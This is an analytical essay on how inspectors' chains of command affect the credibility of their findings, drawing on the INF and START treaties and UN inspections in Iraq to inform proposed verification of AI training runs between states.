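# Who international inspectors answer to: chains of command and the verification of AI training runs

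## What a chain of command is and why it changes what a finding is worth

International inspectors visit sites in one state to check whether that state is keeping an agreement with others. They have worked at missile factories, chemical plants and nuclear reactors. National inspectors work for one government and follow its orders when they check another state. Secretariat inspectors work for an international organisation, which forbids them to take instructions from any government. A few agreements use joint teams with members from rival sides. An inspector's chain of command is made up of those who appoint, pay, instruct and can recall the inspector, and those who receive the inspector's report.

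No inspectors of this kind exist for AI, and diplomacy in 2026 has not come close to creating any. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. President Trump told reporters that his country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He and President Xi later agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Any claim about AI inspectors is therefore an inference from older treaties, written proposals and evidence about auditors.

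### Limits on training, and what a state can check from outside

A training run is the computation that sets or adjusts an AI model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine how it responds. Developers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the training of that year's most powerful systems at roughly 10^25 FLOP. An agreement could set a FLOP threshold and forbid runs above it, or allow them only under licence.

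The usual reason for wanting a limit is to gain time. Wasil and colleagues argue that countries racing one another may not leave themselves enough to develop and test safeguards. Before the September summit, the Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, made a similar case that research on controlling AI needs time most, and that the two governments could create some. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, doubt whether the benefits of "pacing" AI development outweigh the downsides, but they still want faster work on verification so that states that distrust each other could reach an agreement if they need one. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a weaker bargain than a cap, in which the United States and China would declare their large runs in advance, accept monitoring of them and carry on developing. Each side would get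 warning of what the other is doing, though Daley concedes that the country in the lead would have little reason to join if it expected to stay ahead.

All of these bargains need some way to check compliance. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes verification as a way for countries to pursue shared commitments with more confidence that others are upholding them, though the mechanisms it discusses vary in maturity. Most proposals start with computing power. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) explains that controls on chips are easier to verify than controls on data or algorithms because chips are physical objects. A large training run also needs a great deal of electricity and coordination, and it can leave evidence before the model is finished. But computing power is still a proxy for capability.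 Better algorithms can get more capability out of the same amount of computation, and Daley notes that a model can gain new abilities from extra computation when it is used, without a new training run.

States already monitor each other remotely through satellites, signals interception and other methods known as national technical means. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, adds that the phrase is also a euphemism for everything a state's intelligence services can find out. These methods are of some use for monitoring AI training. Wasil and colleagues list infrared images of waste heat, power consumption, customs records for chips, large payments and tips from insiders. An analyst who knows how much energy enters a data centre can roughly estimate how many operations it performs, though perhaps only well enough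 to catch large violations. To avoid detection, a cheat could build underground, pump heat into a lake, put the data centre inside a power plant or split the work among smaller sites.

A building full of chips looks much the same from orbit whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot reliably learn the details of one another's computations, and that unilateral methods are therefore of limited use for enforcing rules about them. Inspectors on site can count chips, interview staff and read training records, but Wasil and colleagues think a visit to a data centre would probably expose an unauthorised run only if the chips kept activity logs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, combines in-person inspectors with tamper-proof cameras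 and mechanisms on the chips.

What inspectors bring home is partly measurement and partly testimony. Governments that had nobody in the building must decide how far to believe it.

### Findings and compliance judgements

A finding is the inspectors' statement of what they observed or measured. A compliance judgement is the decision, usually political, on whether the finding amounts to a breach. For example, inspectors at a data centre might report 20,000 chips where the operator declared 19,000, and a week of missing logs. That finding would not establish whether the operator miscounted, whether the gap is large enough to matter or whether anybody meant to deceive. UNIDIR assigns such questions to the compliance process, which has to separate minor breaches from substantial ones and accidents from deliberate acts.

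Different people usually do the two jobs. Under the American-Russian arms treaties, representatives of the two governments meet in private to discuss compliance, and if they cannot agree, the aggrieved side decides for itself what to do, including whether to withdraw. Under multilateral treaties, questions of compliance normally go to an executive body of member states, and serious cases may reach the UN Security Council.

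Politics also sets the standard of proof. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, not a seismologist's judgment. The treaty the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that would have required on-site inspectors.

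An independent inspectorate can therefore protect a finding without controlling what governments conclude from it, so a disputed compliance judgement is poor evidence that the inspectors did bad work.

### The five links

A government that uses national inspectors appoints them itself. A secretariat may keep permanent staff or call on people whom member states have nominated in advance. The inspected party (the state and, through it, the company whose site is being checked) usually has a say too. UNIDIR notes that the inspected party can normally object to individuals before an inspection begins, and that some treaties let it reject all inspectors of a particular nationality.

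Inspectors also differ in who pays them. A national inspector draws a government salary, while an international agency normally pays its inspectors from members' contributions, which are roughly in line with the size of their economies. Under secondment, however, a government lends an employee to an international body and often keeps paying the salary, so the inspector works for the international body but still depends on the government for income.

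Instructions determine where inspectors look, what they measure and what they leave out. The treaty limits these choices, often through managed access, which means negotiated limits on what inspectors may see that protect secrets but still make the check possible. A country can also influence inspectors without giving them orders. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons, rely partly on voluntary tips from national intelligence services to find secret nuclear sites. Whoever supplies the tips has some control over where inspectors go, and UNIDIR warns that an organisation that comes to depend on one or a few countries for such information may compromise its impartiality.

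Inspectors normally give their report to the body that organised the inspection and to the inspected party. After a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site, normally at another state's request, the state that asked for it may get a copy too. A ministry that holds the only copy can shelve the report or release only the parts that suit it. The inspected party also has reason to care who receives the report. Daley observes that the evidence needed to check a training run could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are, so a report that goes straight to a rival government also gives it intelligence.

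The power to recall inspectors is the easiest part of a chain of command to overlook, because it can affect findings even when no one uses it. An inspector who expects to lose the posting over an unwelcome finding may soften the finding without being asked. A government that can withdraw its people from a team may also be able to stop an inspection halfway.

These links need not all lead to the same institution. A seconded inspector may take instructions from a secretariat but be paid by a ministry that can also recall them. "Independent" is too coarse a word to describe this arrangement, so an outsider judging what the finding is worth has to ask about each link separately.

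### Which arrangements states have chosen

Researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden maintain the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*, which include datasets on the contents of arms control treaties. Working from these, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish three inspector models:

- party-on-party, in which states inspect each other;
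- agreement-established, in which the treaty creates a new organisation to do the inspecting;
- delegated, in which the treaty uses the inspectors of an organisation that already exists.

The first model corresponds to national inspectors and the other two, broadly, to secretariat inspectors. Joint teams have no category of their own.

The data cover 99 verification mechanisms from 1959 to 2015. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found that 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral treaties (95%) were party-on-party, meaning that states inspected each other. Party-on-party mechanisms were also a slight majority in multilateral treaties, at 53%. Another 26% used bodies that the treaty created, and 21% used existing bodies. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count both kinds of body as institutional inspectors, which gives 47.4% of multilateral mechanisms (about 18 of 38), against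 4.9% of bilateral ones (3 of 61).

Chennery and colleagues trace the 99 mechanisms to 31 treaties, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues trace them to 33. Neither team explains the difference. Their percentages are consistent, so the discrepancy probably comes from how they counted treaties and has little effect on the shares. A more serious limitation is that the shares count mechanisms rather than treaties. One treaty with an elaborate inspection system contributes many entries, so the 61 bilateral cases represent far fewer than 61 separate decisions by different governments.

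The frequency of an arrangement also does not show that it works. Andersson Sundén and colleagues give a practical reason for the pattern: two states can manage mutual inspection, but coordinating hundreds of such pairings would be difficult. They also argue that findings from a neutral secretariat are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. That may well be right, but the figures cannot confirm it because they record only which inspectors the treaties provided for, not who believed them. Chennery and colleagues offer more relevant evidence from challenge inspections, where institutional bodies account for 9 of 13 cases despite making up only 21% of all mechanisms. They take this as a sign that credibility matters most when somebody is making an accusation. But 13 cases is a small sample, and they cluster in multilateral treaties, so the size of the membership could explain the result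 just as well.

Other evidence weighs against a simple ranking. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored the verification intensity of 31 agreements from the same database on a 100-point scale. The top three were bilateral treaties between Washington and Moscow, with START I at 58.69, New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. The formula partly favours that result because it gives more weight to depth of access and the number of mechanisms than to the inspectors' independence, and it too measures provisions on paper. Baker, who looked at performance, found that the strongest systems in each branch of nuclear arms control, including the American-Russian inspections and the most demanding form of IAEA inspection, had no known major failures when he wrote. Both kinds of system had weaker forerunners, and the early IAEA version repeatedly missed undeclared facilities.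 On that record, either model can detect cheating, but that doesn't settle whether anyone else accepts the result.

### What a suspected order does to a report

A small calculation shows how much the chain of command can matter. The numbers are illustrative and describe no real inspectorate.

Suppose an outsider puts the chance of a violation at 10% before any inspection, and that honest inspectors detect 90% of violations and raise a false alarm in 2% of cases where the state has complied. Out of 1,000 inspections, 100 involve a violation and 900 do not. The inspectors correctly report 90 violations and wrongly report 18, so a report of a violation is right in 90 of 108 cases, or about 83%. A clean report is wrong in 10 of 892 cases, or about 1.1%.

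Now suppose the outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that the inspectors' superiors would order them to report a violation regardless of what they saw, and that the inspectors would obey. Among the 100 violators, inspectors accuse 30 on orders and honestly catch 90% of the other 70, or 63, for a total of 93 reports. Among the 900 compliant states, they accuse 270 on orders and make honest mistakes about 2% of the other 630, or about 12.6, for a total of 282.6 reports. A report of a violation is now right in 93 of 375.6 cases, or about 25%.

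Superiors may also be suspected of ordering clean reports, for instance to protect an ally or a trade deal. If the 30% chance is that they would order a clean report, then 37 of the 100 violators get one (30 by order and 7 through honest error), as do 887.4 of the 900 compliant states. The chance of a violation after a clean report is 37 out of 924.4, or 4.0%.

| What the outsider suspects | Report | From 100 violators | From 900 compliant states | Chance of a violation |
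|---|---|---|---|---|
| No orders | Violation | 90 | 18 | 83.3% |
| No orders | Clean | 10 | 882 | 1.1% |
| 30% chance of an order to accuse | Violation | 93 | 282.6 | 24.8% |
| 30% chance of an order to clear | Clean | 37 | 887.4 | 4.0% |

Better instruments hardly help, because nearly all the doubt comes from the possibility that the inspectors were ordered to accuse. If they never missed a violation and never raised a false alarm by mistake, but the outsider was just as suspicious of such an order, a report of a violation would be right in 100 cases out of 370, or 27%.

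How much a suspected order reduces a finding's value also depends on which finding the order favors. An outsider who suspects that inspectors were ordered to report no violation should still give full weight to a report of a violation, since such an order could not have produced it. With 63 honest detections and 12.6 honest false alarms, 83% of violation reports are still correct. A report that goes against the known interest of the inspectors' superiors is worth as much as one from inspectors who have no superiors to please.

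In the model, inspectors always obey orders, and an order is equally likely whether or not a violation took place. Real inspectors sometimes resist, and superiors who already have private grounds for suspicion may be more willing to order an accusation. Accounting for either would narrow the gap between the first and third rows of the table.

### Whom a finding can convince

Only outsiders have to allow for the 30% chance that the finding was dictated, because a government that sends its own inspectors knows what it ordered. If it gave no order, it puts the probability of a violation at 83% after its inspectors report one, while a third government reading the same report puts it at 25%. The first government cannot close that gap by insisting that it is honest, because it would say the same thing if it had dictated the finding.

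This may be tolerable in a treaty between two powers, because the sending government only has to convince itself, and its last resort is withdrawal, which needs nobody else's vote. That may be one reason party-on-party inspection dominates bilateral treaties. A simpler reason is that two states can run it without building an organisation. Under a multilateral treaty, the members of an executive body may have to vote, and most of them will have taken no part in the inspection.

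The distinction is less clear in practice. A single agency may know what the government ordered while the president, the legislature and the next administration do not. States can also distrust international secretariats. UNIDIR observes that many states, especially technically advanced ones, keep their own means of verification even when an international body is doing the work, because they want to judge for themselves.

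Daley notes that a working limit on training runs between the United States and China would depend on other states that host chips, cloud services and training capacity. If American inspectors reported a Chinese violation, or Chinese inspectors an American one, those states would have to decide whether to act against a major customer on the word of its rival's employees.

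## American and Soviet inspectors under the INF and START treaties

In December 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and build no more. In 1988, each country sent its own inspectors to the other's missile bases. START I, which took effect in 1994, and New START, which followed in 2011, limited long-range nuclear weapons and also relied on national inspectors.

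The INF Treaty allowed inspection on a new scale. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, an official history completed in 1993, compares it with a 1986 agreement that let 35 states send small teams to watch one another's military exercises. Those states carried out five inspections in 1987, while the INF Treaty gave the United States and the Soviet Union the right to more than 340 in its first year. Harahan worked for the American inspection agency and the Defense Department reviewed his text, so his book is better evidence of how the system operated than of how well it worked.

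### Who gave the orders

In January 1988 Reagan told the Secretary of Defense to set up the On-Site Inspection Agency. The secretary appointed its director, with the Secretary of State's agreement and the president's approval. The director reported to the under secretary for acquisition, and a committee of three senior defence officials, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, passed down policy from the White House.

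The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a civilian body, both wanted a larger role. They lost partly because the civilian agency had 188 people while the Defense Department had 3.3 million, and inspections might begin within months. The planners also considered the service chiefs' worries about Soviet officers walking around American bases. As a compromise, the new agency's three deputy directors came from the civilian agency, the State Department and the FBI, with the FBI's deputy handling counterintelligence.

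Harahan describes how parts of the government outside the agency analysed the information, committees of the National Security Council debated what it meant, and the president made the final decision on whether Moscow had broken the treaty. Even in a purely national system, then, the people who made the finding were separate from those who judged compliance, although both groups answered to the president.

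The first director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, knew he had no time to write full guidance, and he left many decisions to the officers who led the teams. He chose each of them himself. "Mostly, I wanted somebody whose judgment I could trust," he recalled. Most had at least 15 years of service and spoke Russian. They decided when to begin and end an inspection, and they prepared and signed the report on site.

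On the Soviet side, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in the Ministry of Defence ran the inspections under General Major Vladimir Medvedev. He and Lajoie led the talks on practical arrangements in the spring of 1988 and settled more than a hundred questions, including whether an inspector could carry a notebook and a compass.

### One inspection, from order to report

Under the treaty's inspection protocol, each government had to give the other a list of up to 200 proposed inspectors for visits to bases, all of them its own citizens, within a day of the treaty taking effect. The receiving government had 20 days to accept or refuse each name. It could later demand the removal of anyone who had broken the inspection rules or committed a crime on its territory, and the sending government had to comply at once. So although Washington appointed, paid and instructed its inspectors, Moscow had some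 power over who stayed on the list.

Inspectors also had diplomatic immunity, and their hosts could not search their papers. Without that protection, a host could have arrested an inspector to seize embarrassing notes. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Inspection Protocol* contains similar rules on removal and immunity for START I.

An American team of ten usually gathered in Washington and flew to Frankfurt or to Yokota Air Base near Tokyo, where it received equipment and final instructions. An Air Force plane then took it to Moscow or to Ulan-Ude in Siberia. Soviet escorts examined the equipment on arrival to make sure it could be used only for the inspection. For a first inspection, meant to check the declared inventory, the team leader named the site between four and 48 hours after the scheduled landing. The hosts then had nine hours to get the team there, which left little time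 to hide anything as large as a missile.

At the base, the escorts told the inspection team's leader how many missiles and launchers were present and handed over a diagram. The team had 24 hours to inspect, or up to 32 if the escorts agreed. It could look inside any building, container or vehicle big enough to hold a banned item, and no such vehicle could leave unchecked. Inspectors could view and measure the missiles only from the outside. They could bring measuring tapes, scales and radiation detectors, but only the escorts could use the cameras. The escorts took instant photographs at the inspectors' request, and each side kept a print.

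If something remained unclear, the inspectors asked the escorts to explain it. If the escorts could not resolve the question, the inspectors recorded it in the report with the escorts' explanation and any photographs. The team leader had four hours after the inspection to complete the report, and he and an escort both signed it. Each government kept a copy, and the inspected side could add written comments. When the Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20 missiles at Kapustin Yar in May 1991, an American navy captain and a Soviet colonel signed the report.

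The second signature, from the escort, did much to make up for the inspectors' partisanship. Once a Soviet escort had signed for the length of a missile, Moscow could hardly dispute the measurement later, though signing did not mean agreeing with any American conclusion about the missile. Neither government could quietly alter its own copy, because the other held a duplicate.

Disagreements about what the facts meant went to the Special Verification Commission, where representatives of the two governments met. It had no neutral chairman, and neither side could outvote the other. START I and New START had similar bilateral commissions.

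### Living at the factory gate

The INF Treaty let up to 30 Americans live beside one Soviet factory, the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant west of the Urals, and watch its gates around the clock. The plant had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. One stage of the SS-25 looked like a stage of the SS-20 from outside, so it was hard to tell from satellite images whether the plant was shipping banned missiles as permitted ones. The Soviet Union gained the same right to monitor the Hercules plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile.

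The inspectors could not enter either plant, but they could patrol the perimeter. Large shipments had to leave through one gate, and sensors covered up to two other exits. Before any load big enough to be a banned missile reached the gate, the hosts declared it. Inspectors could weigh and measure the vehicle, image the inside of a missile's canister and, eight times a year, have a canister opened to measure the missile. Each month they gave their hosts a report in English and Russian. With permission, they could travel up to 50 kilometres from the plant for leisure, usually accompanied.

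Andersson Sundén and colleagues' opening example of inspection between rivals is Votkinsk, where, they note, American inspectors stayed for thirteen years under the INF Treaty. A monitoring team then remained there under START I until December 2009.

Monitoring the factory gate worked because a missile is large and has to leave by road or rail. A trained AI model can leave a data centre over a cable, so the same method might help inspectors count chips but would not show what the chips had computed.

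### What the inspectors found and missed

The INF Treaty provided for five kinds of inspection. The figures below, from Harahan, are for the inspections the treaty allowed each side. Each side may have carried out fewer.

| Kind of inspection | Purpose | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Check the declared missiles and launchers at each listed site | Ten inspectors, during 60 days from July 1988 |
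| Elimination | Watch the destruction of missiles and launchers | Up to 20 inspectors |
| Closeout | Confirm that a site had stopped all work on banned missiles | Ten inspectors, within 60 days of notice |
| Short-notice | Look for banned items at active or closed sites | Ten inspectors; 20 visits a year for three years, then 15 for five and 10 for five |
| Portal monitoring | Check what left one factory | Up to 30 resident inspectors, for 3 to 13 years |

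Each side could make up to 185 short-notice visits over thirteen years. The Soviet Union had declared 130 sites and the United States 31, so equal quotas gave Soviet inspectors many more visits per site. The two countries destroyed all 2,692 missiles by the 1991 deadline.

Baker also finds no known major failures under START I and New START. Across the nuclear treaties he studied, he counts at most a few serious attempts at cheating, and says the strongest verification systems caught all of them. But he is judging whole systems, including satellites, spies and radar, so his verdict does not show how much the inspectors added. Undiscovered cheating would also not appear in the record.

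The inspections could miss missiles held by the Soviet Union's allies. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23 missiles, a type the INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy, and Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have them too. Moscow said it had transferred them before signing the treaty. American teams had been inspecting Soviet bases in East Germany and Czechoslovakia since 1988, but they had no right to search East German or Czechoslovak army bases.

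The most serious known violation came after the INF inspections had ended in 2001. American intelligence detected tests of a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, and in 2014 the State Department publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said Russia had first flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed if the missile was not meant for use from the ground. Russia had then flown the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Coats argued that the tests together had given Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range.

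Russian officials replied that the missile could fly no further than 480 kilometres. They also accused the United States of breaking the treaty, partly by installing launchers in Romania that they said could fire cruise missiles. In January 2019 they displayed the 9M729's canister and launcher near Moscow. American officials declined to attend because seeing a parked missile would not show how far it could fly. The bilateral commission had already discussed the dispute without settling it, and the United States left the treaty that August.

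Inspectors might have helped, for example by measuring the missile and estimating how much fuel it could hold. But the short-notice visits covered only listed sites, and much of the American case relied on flight tests that inspectors would not have seen.

### Why partisanship did little harm

American inspectors at Soviet bases openly worked for the US government, and the treaties did not require them to be neutral. This did little harm because each government only had to satisfy itself that the other was complying, and it knew what orders it had given its own inspectors.

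The kind of evidence also made it harder for inspectors to slant their findings. They mostly counted and measured large metal objects while an escort watched, and an American inspector who reported a nonexistent launcher would have needed a Soviet signature on the report. An inspection that required more interpretation, such as deciding whether computer logs were complete, would be easier for a partisan inspector to slant.

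Reciprocity also restrained both sides. The On-Site Inspection Agency sent teams to Soviet bases and escorted Soviet teams around American ones, so it would have to deal with the consequences if its own inspectors behaved badly. A government that refused inspectors without cause or delayed a team at the airport could expect the same treatment. In the 1988 talks, Lajoie and Medvedev had to agree on procedures that each side could use and would also have to accept from the other.

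It is harder to tell how much of the good conduct came from reciprocity, because the first inspections coincided with the end of the Cold War, when Gorbachev wanted better relations and was giving up whole classes of missile. The system ran smoothly between 1988 and 1991 but might have fared worse in 1983. Reciprocity also does little to restrain a government that no longer values its own inspections, since it loses nothing it wants when the other side retaliates.

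### When other states need to know

The INF Treaty affected countries that had no inspectors of their own. American missiles covered by the treaty were based in Britain, Italy, Belgium, West Germany and the Netherlands, where Soviet teams inspected them with American escorts. The allied governments wanted to know how intrusive the visits would be, and Harahan reports that Lajoie went to Belgium to brief NATO representatives. Those governments could not send their own teams to the Soviet Union to check whether the missiles aimed at them were gone.

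They also had no right to see the reports. Inspectors could disclose what they had learned only with their own government's permission, even after they had left the job. A signed report might have convinced a third government, but that government could see it only if the American or Soviet government chose to share it.

In December 2018, after years of American briefings, NATO's foreign ministers backed the American accusation that Russia's 9M729 missile violated the INF Treaty. These allies shared intelligence and had a common interest in the answer. A government with close ties to both Washington and Moscow had to weigh secret American evidence against Russia's denial, with no inspection report to help it decide.

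### How New START's inspections ended

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, during which its inspectors could count the warheads on a missile they chose, among other things. The two sides carried out 328 inspections in all, according to the State Department.

Both governments stopped the visits in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In February 2021 they extended the treaty for five years, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, although the visits were still suspended.

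The United States tried to restart inspections in August 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but Russia refused. The Russian foreign ministry argued that Western restrictions on flights and visas would keep its inspectors out while American inspectors could still come in, which American officials disputed. Whether or not the complaint was sincere, reciprocity had restrained both sides and now gave Russia a reason to stop inspections. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, saying that he could not allow Americans into nuclear sites while the United States and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine.

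Satellites continued to watch missile fields, but they cannot count the warheads inside a missile. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number during portions of 2024". The assessment is tentative, and inspectors had once helped to answer this kind of question. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank in Washington, says the treaty's expiry also ended the exchange of information and closed the bilateral commission as a channel for talks.

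Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to New START's main limits for another year, without verification. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American reply (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The United States wanted a new agreement that included China, which refused. The day after the expiry, the Kremlin said both sides saw a need to begin talks quickly.

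Those talks had not begun by late November. Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but gave no date and announced no arms control negotiations (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The next day Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said he saw no grounds to expect formal talks soon, either with the United States alone or with China as well (Interfax, *Ryabkov sees no grounds for an early resumption of dialogue on nuclear arms*). No treaty now gives American or Russian inspectors the right to check the other country's long-range nuclear weapons.

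## The UN inspectors in Iraq: staff on loan, then staff of the UN

American inspectors under the INF Treaty had to satisfy only their own government, whereas the inspectors the United Nations sent to Iraq had to satisfy the Security Council, which has fifteen member governments, five of which (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China) can veto its decisions. In April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the Council passed Resolution 687, which required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. Other countries could not buy Iraqi oil until Iraq complied, so Iraq and its former customers stood to gain or lose a great deal of money depending on what the inspectors reported.

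The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which inspected Iraq from 1991 to 1998, borrowed its inspectors from governments. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which replaced it in December 1999, hired its own inspectors and inspected for less than four months, just before the 2003 invasion. The IAEA, whose routine inspections had missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme before 1991, carried out the nuclear inspections alongside both.

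### UNSCOM's chain of command

UNSCOM belonged to the Security Council and answered to it rather than to the UN Secretary-General (Buchanan 2001, *Yale-UN Oral History Interview*). Ewen Buchanan became its information officer in 1995, and the British Foreign Office paid his salary. Other governments likewise paid the professional staff they supplied. The UN paid the accounts staff, travel clerks and secretaries, and gave inspectors in Iraq about $100 a day for hotels and other local costs.

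UNSCOM's chairman recruited staff by writing to governments to ask for a named person or for someone with a particular skill, such as knowledge of chemical weapons. Recruits signed a contract promising to take no instructions from any government and to share no information without permission. But their salaries and future careers still depended on their home governments.

UNSCOM's deputy chairman was always an American. Duelfer (2000) says in *Interview with Charles Duelfer* that he came on secondment from the State Department in 1993, after UNSCOM's first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, picked him from several candidates. Part of his job was to tell Ekéus what people in Washington really meant. By 1997 Iraq was complaining about UNSCOM's "Anglo-Saxons", and Russia proposed five deputies, one for each permanent member of the Security Council, but the proposal failed.

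Funding was another weakness. UNSCOM began without an approved budget and relied on donations and frozen Iraqi assets, and Ekéus complained that he spent much of his time fundraising. From 1996 it received 0.8% of the revenue from the limited oil sales that the Council had begun to allow Iraq. This made it less dependent on donors for cash, but the inspectors' governments still paid their salaries.

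### What the loans bought

UNSCOM had a team in Iraq within two months of its creation. Buchanan says the UN's purchasing system could take six months to supply a photocopier, while a friendly government might deliver computers the next day. France gave protective suits, Britain computers, the United States laboratory equipment and Germany helicopters. The United States also flew a U-2 spy plane for UNSCOM and never billed for it. Duelfer put the cost at about $7 million a year.

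The loans also brought in people the UN could not easily have hired. Few people have produced biological agents in bulk or put them into weapons, and those who have tend to work for governments. UNMOVIC, the successor to UNSCOM, acknowledges in its *Compendium*, a history of both inspectorates, that many countries offered UNSCOM their best experts in the early years. Later they were more inclined to send less experienced people.

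In the summer of 1991, UNSCOM and the IAEA found that Iraq's chemical, missile and nuclear programmes were much larger than it had admitted. The biological programme took longer to uncover, partly because UNSCOM had no full-time biologist until 1994. Once UNSCOM began to investigate it properly, it learned from suppliers and from data in Iraq that the country had bought tons of growth medium, which is used to grow bacteria and which hospitals buy by the kilogram. Iraqi officials blamed the purchases on uneducated clerks with too much money to spend. In July 1995 they admitted that Iraq had run an offensive biological weapons programme, but denied having put the agents into weapons.

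Ekéus had made a concession to get that admission. According to Duelfer, the Iraqis offered to disclose their biological weapons work if UNSCOM's June report to the Council was favourable about chemical weapons and missiles. UNSCOM wrote a report that was positive enough, over the objections of Duelfer and others on the staff. No government had ordered UNSCOM to do so. An inspectorate's chairman can have his own reasons to shade a finding, and a rule against government instructions doesn't remove them.

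The following month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of his weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a large collection of documents, which it said had been at Kamel's chicken farm. UNSCOM's staff were embarrassed by how much they had missed and began to investigate the Iraqi security services that had been hiding material from them. In November Jordan used a tip from UNSCOM to intercept missile guidance systems on their way to Iraq. UNSCOM also traced secret dealings between Iraq and more than 500 companies in more than 40 countries over its lifetime, according to Mathews (2004), in *UN Inspection in Iraq Was No Sham*.

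Much of this relied on intelligence from governments. At first the United States even had to provide the maps. From 1994 Israeli experts briefed UNSCOM on Iraq's Scud missiles, and later on how Iraq's security services worked. But Duelfer believes that by 1995 UNSCOM knew far more about Iraq's weapons than any government did. American agencies could learn things from UNSCOM that they couldn't learn any other way.

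### The espionage allegations

Iraq accused UNSCOM of being more interested in collecting intelligence than in disarmament. Duelfer, speaking after UNSCOM had closed, confirmed much of the complaint. When asked how much information governments had received through their nationals on the staff, he answered, "Frankly, a lot." He assumed that many recruits came from their countries' security establishments and was not surprised, because the Red Cross does not employ ballistic missile experts.

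Duelfer also described Gateway, an office in Bahrain that the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia ran for inspectors on their way into Iraq. It offered maps, cameras and a room that Iraqi agents could not easily bug. UNSCOM did not control Gateway, and each chief inspector decided whether to use it. Inspectors often talked to its staff on the way out too, and Duelfer did not doubt that the four governments learned something from the inspectors.

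UNSCOM had gone further and intercepted Iraqi communications. Duelfer defended this, describing it as collection in "the non-visual part of the spectrum". UNSCOM already used the U-2 to watch Iraqi convoys form up to avoid its inspectors, and he thought listening to the Iraqis served the same purpose. He said the Security Council ultimately did not want to be involved in the interceptions.

Press reports in early 1999 went beyond what Duelfer later confirmed. In March, the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had for years used UNSCOM as cover to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without UNSCOM's knowledge. If so, the United States was using the inspectors to spy for its own purposes, which is a more serious charge than helping them spy on Iraq for UNSCOM. American officials maintained that their help had served UNSCOM's mandate.

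Duelfer denied that governments had planted people on the staff. He said UNSCOM asked for experts and governments supplied them, apart from one or two late exceptions, which he attributed to politics. But he could not say what governments did with the information their people brought home. He was an American official on loan to UNSCOM and had good reason to play down how much information reached Washington, so his admissions are better evidence than his denials.

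Iraq spied on UNSCOM as well. When Ekéus met Hussein Kamel in Jordan, he brought an interpreter from UNSCOM's Baghdad office. Kamel demanded that the man leave when he learned he was Syrian, and explained that Iraq had been paying a Syrian interpreter at UNSCOM. Duelfer was never sure that it was the same man, but he was certain that in another case Iraq had paid someone on the UN payroll, so a UN salary evidently did not guarantee loyalty to the UN.

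### How much damage the allegations did

UNMOVIC's history reports a "strong perception" that UNSCOM was compromised and under American, and perhaps to a lesser degree British, influence. In the autumn of 1997 Iraq barred American inspectors for a time. Early the next year the Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, negotiated in Baghdad over access to presidential sites. Duelfer recalls that Annan used the word "cowboys" about UNSCOM when he briefed the Council on his return, and Duelfer drafted a letter of resignation.

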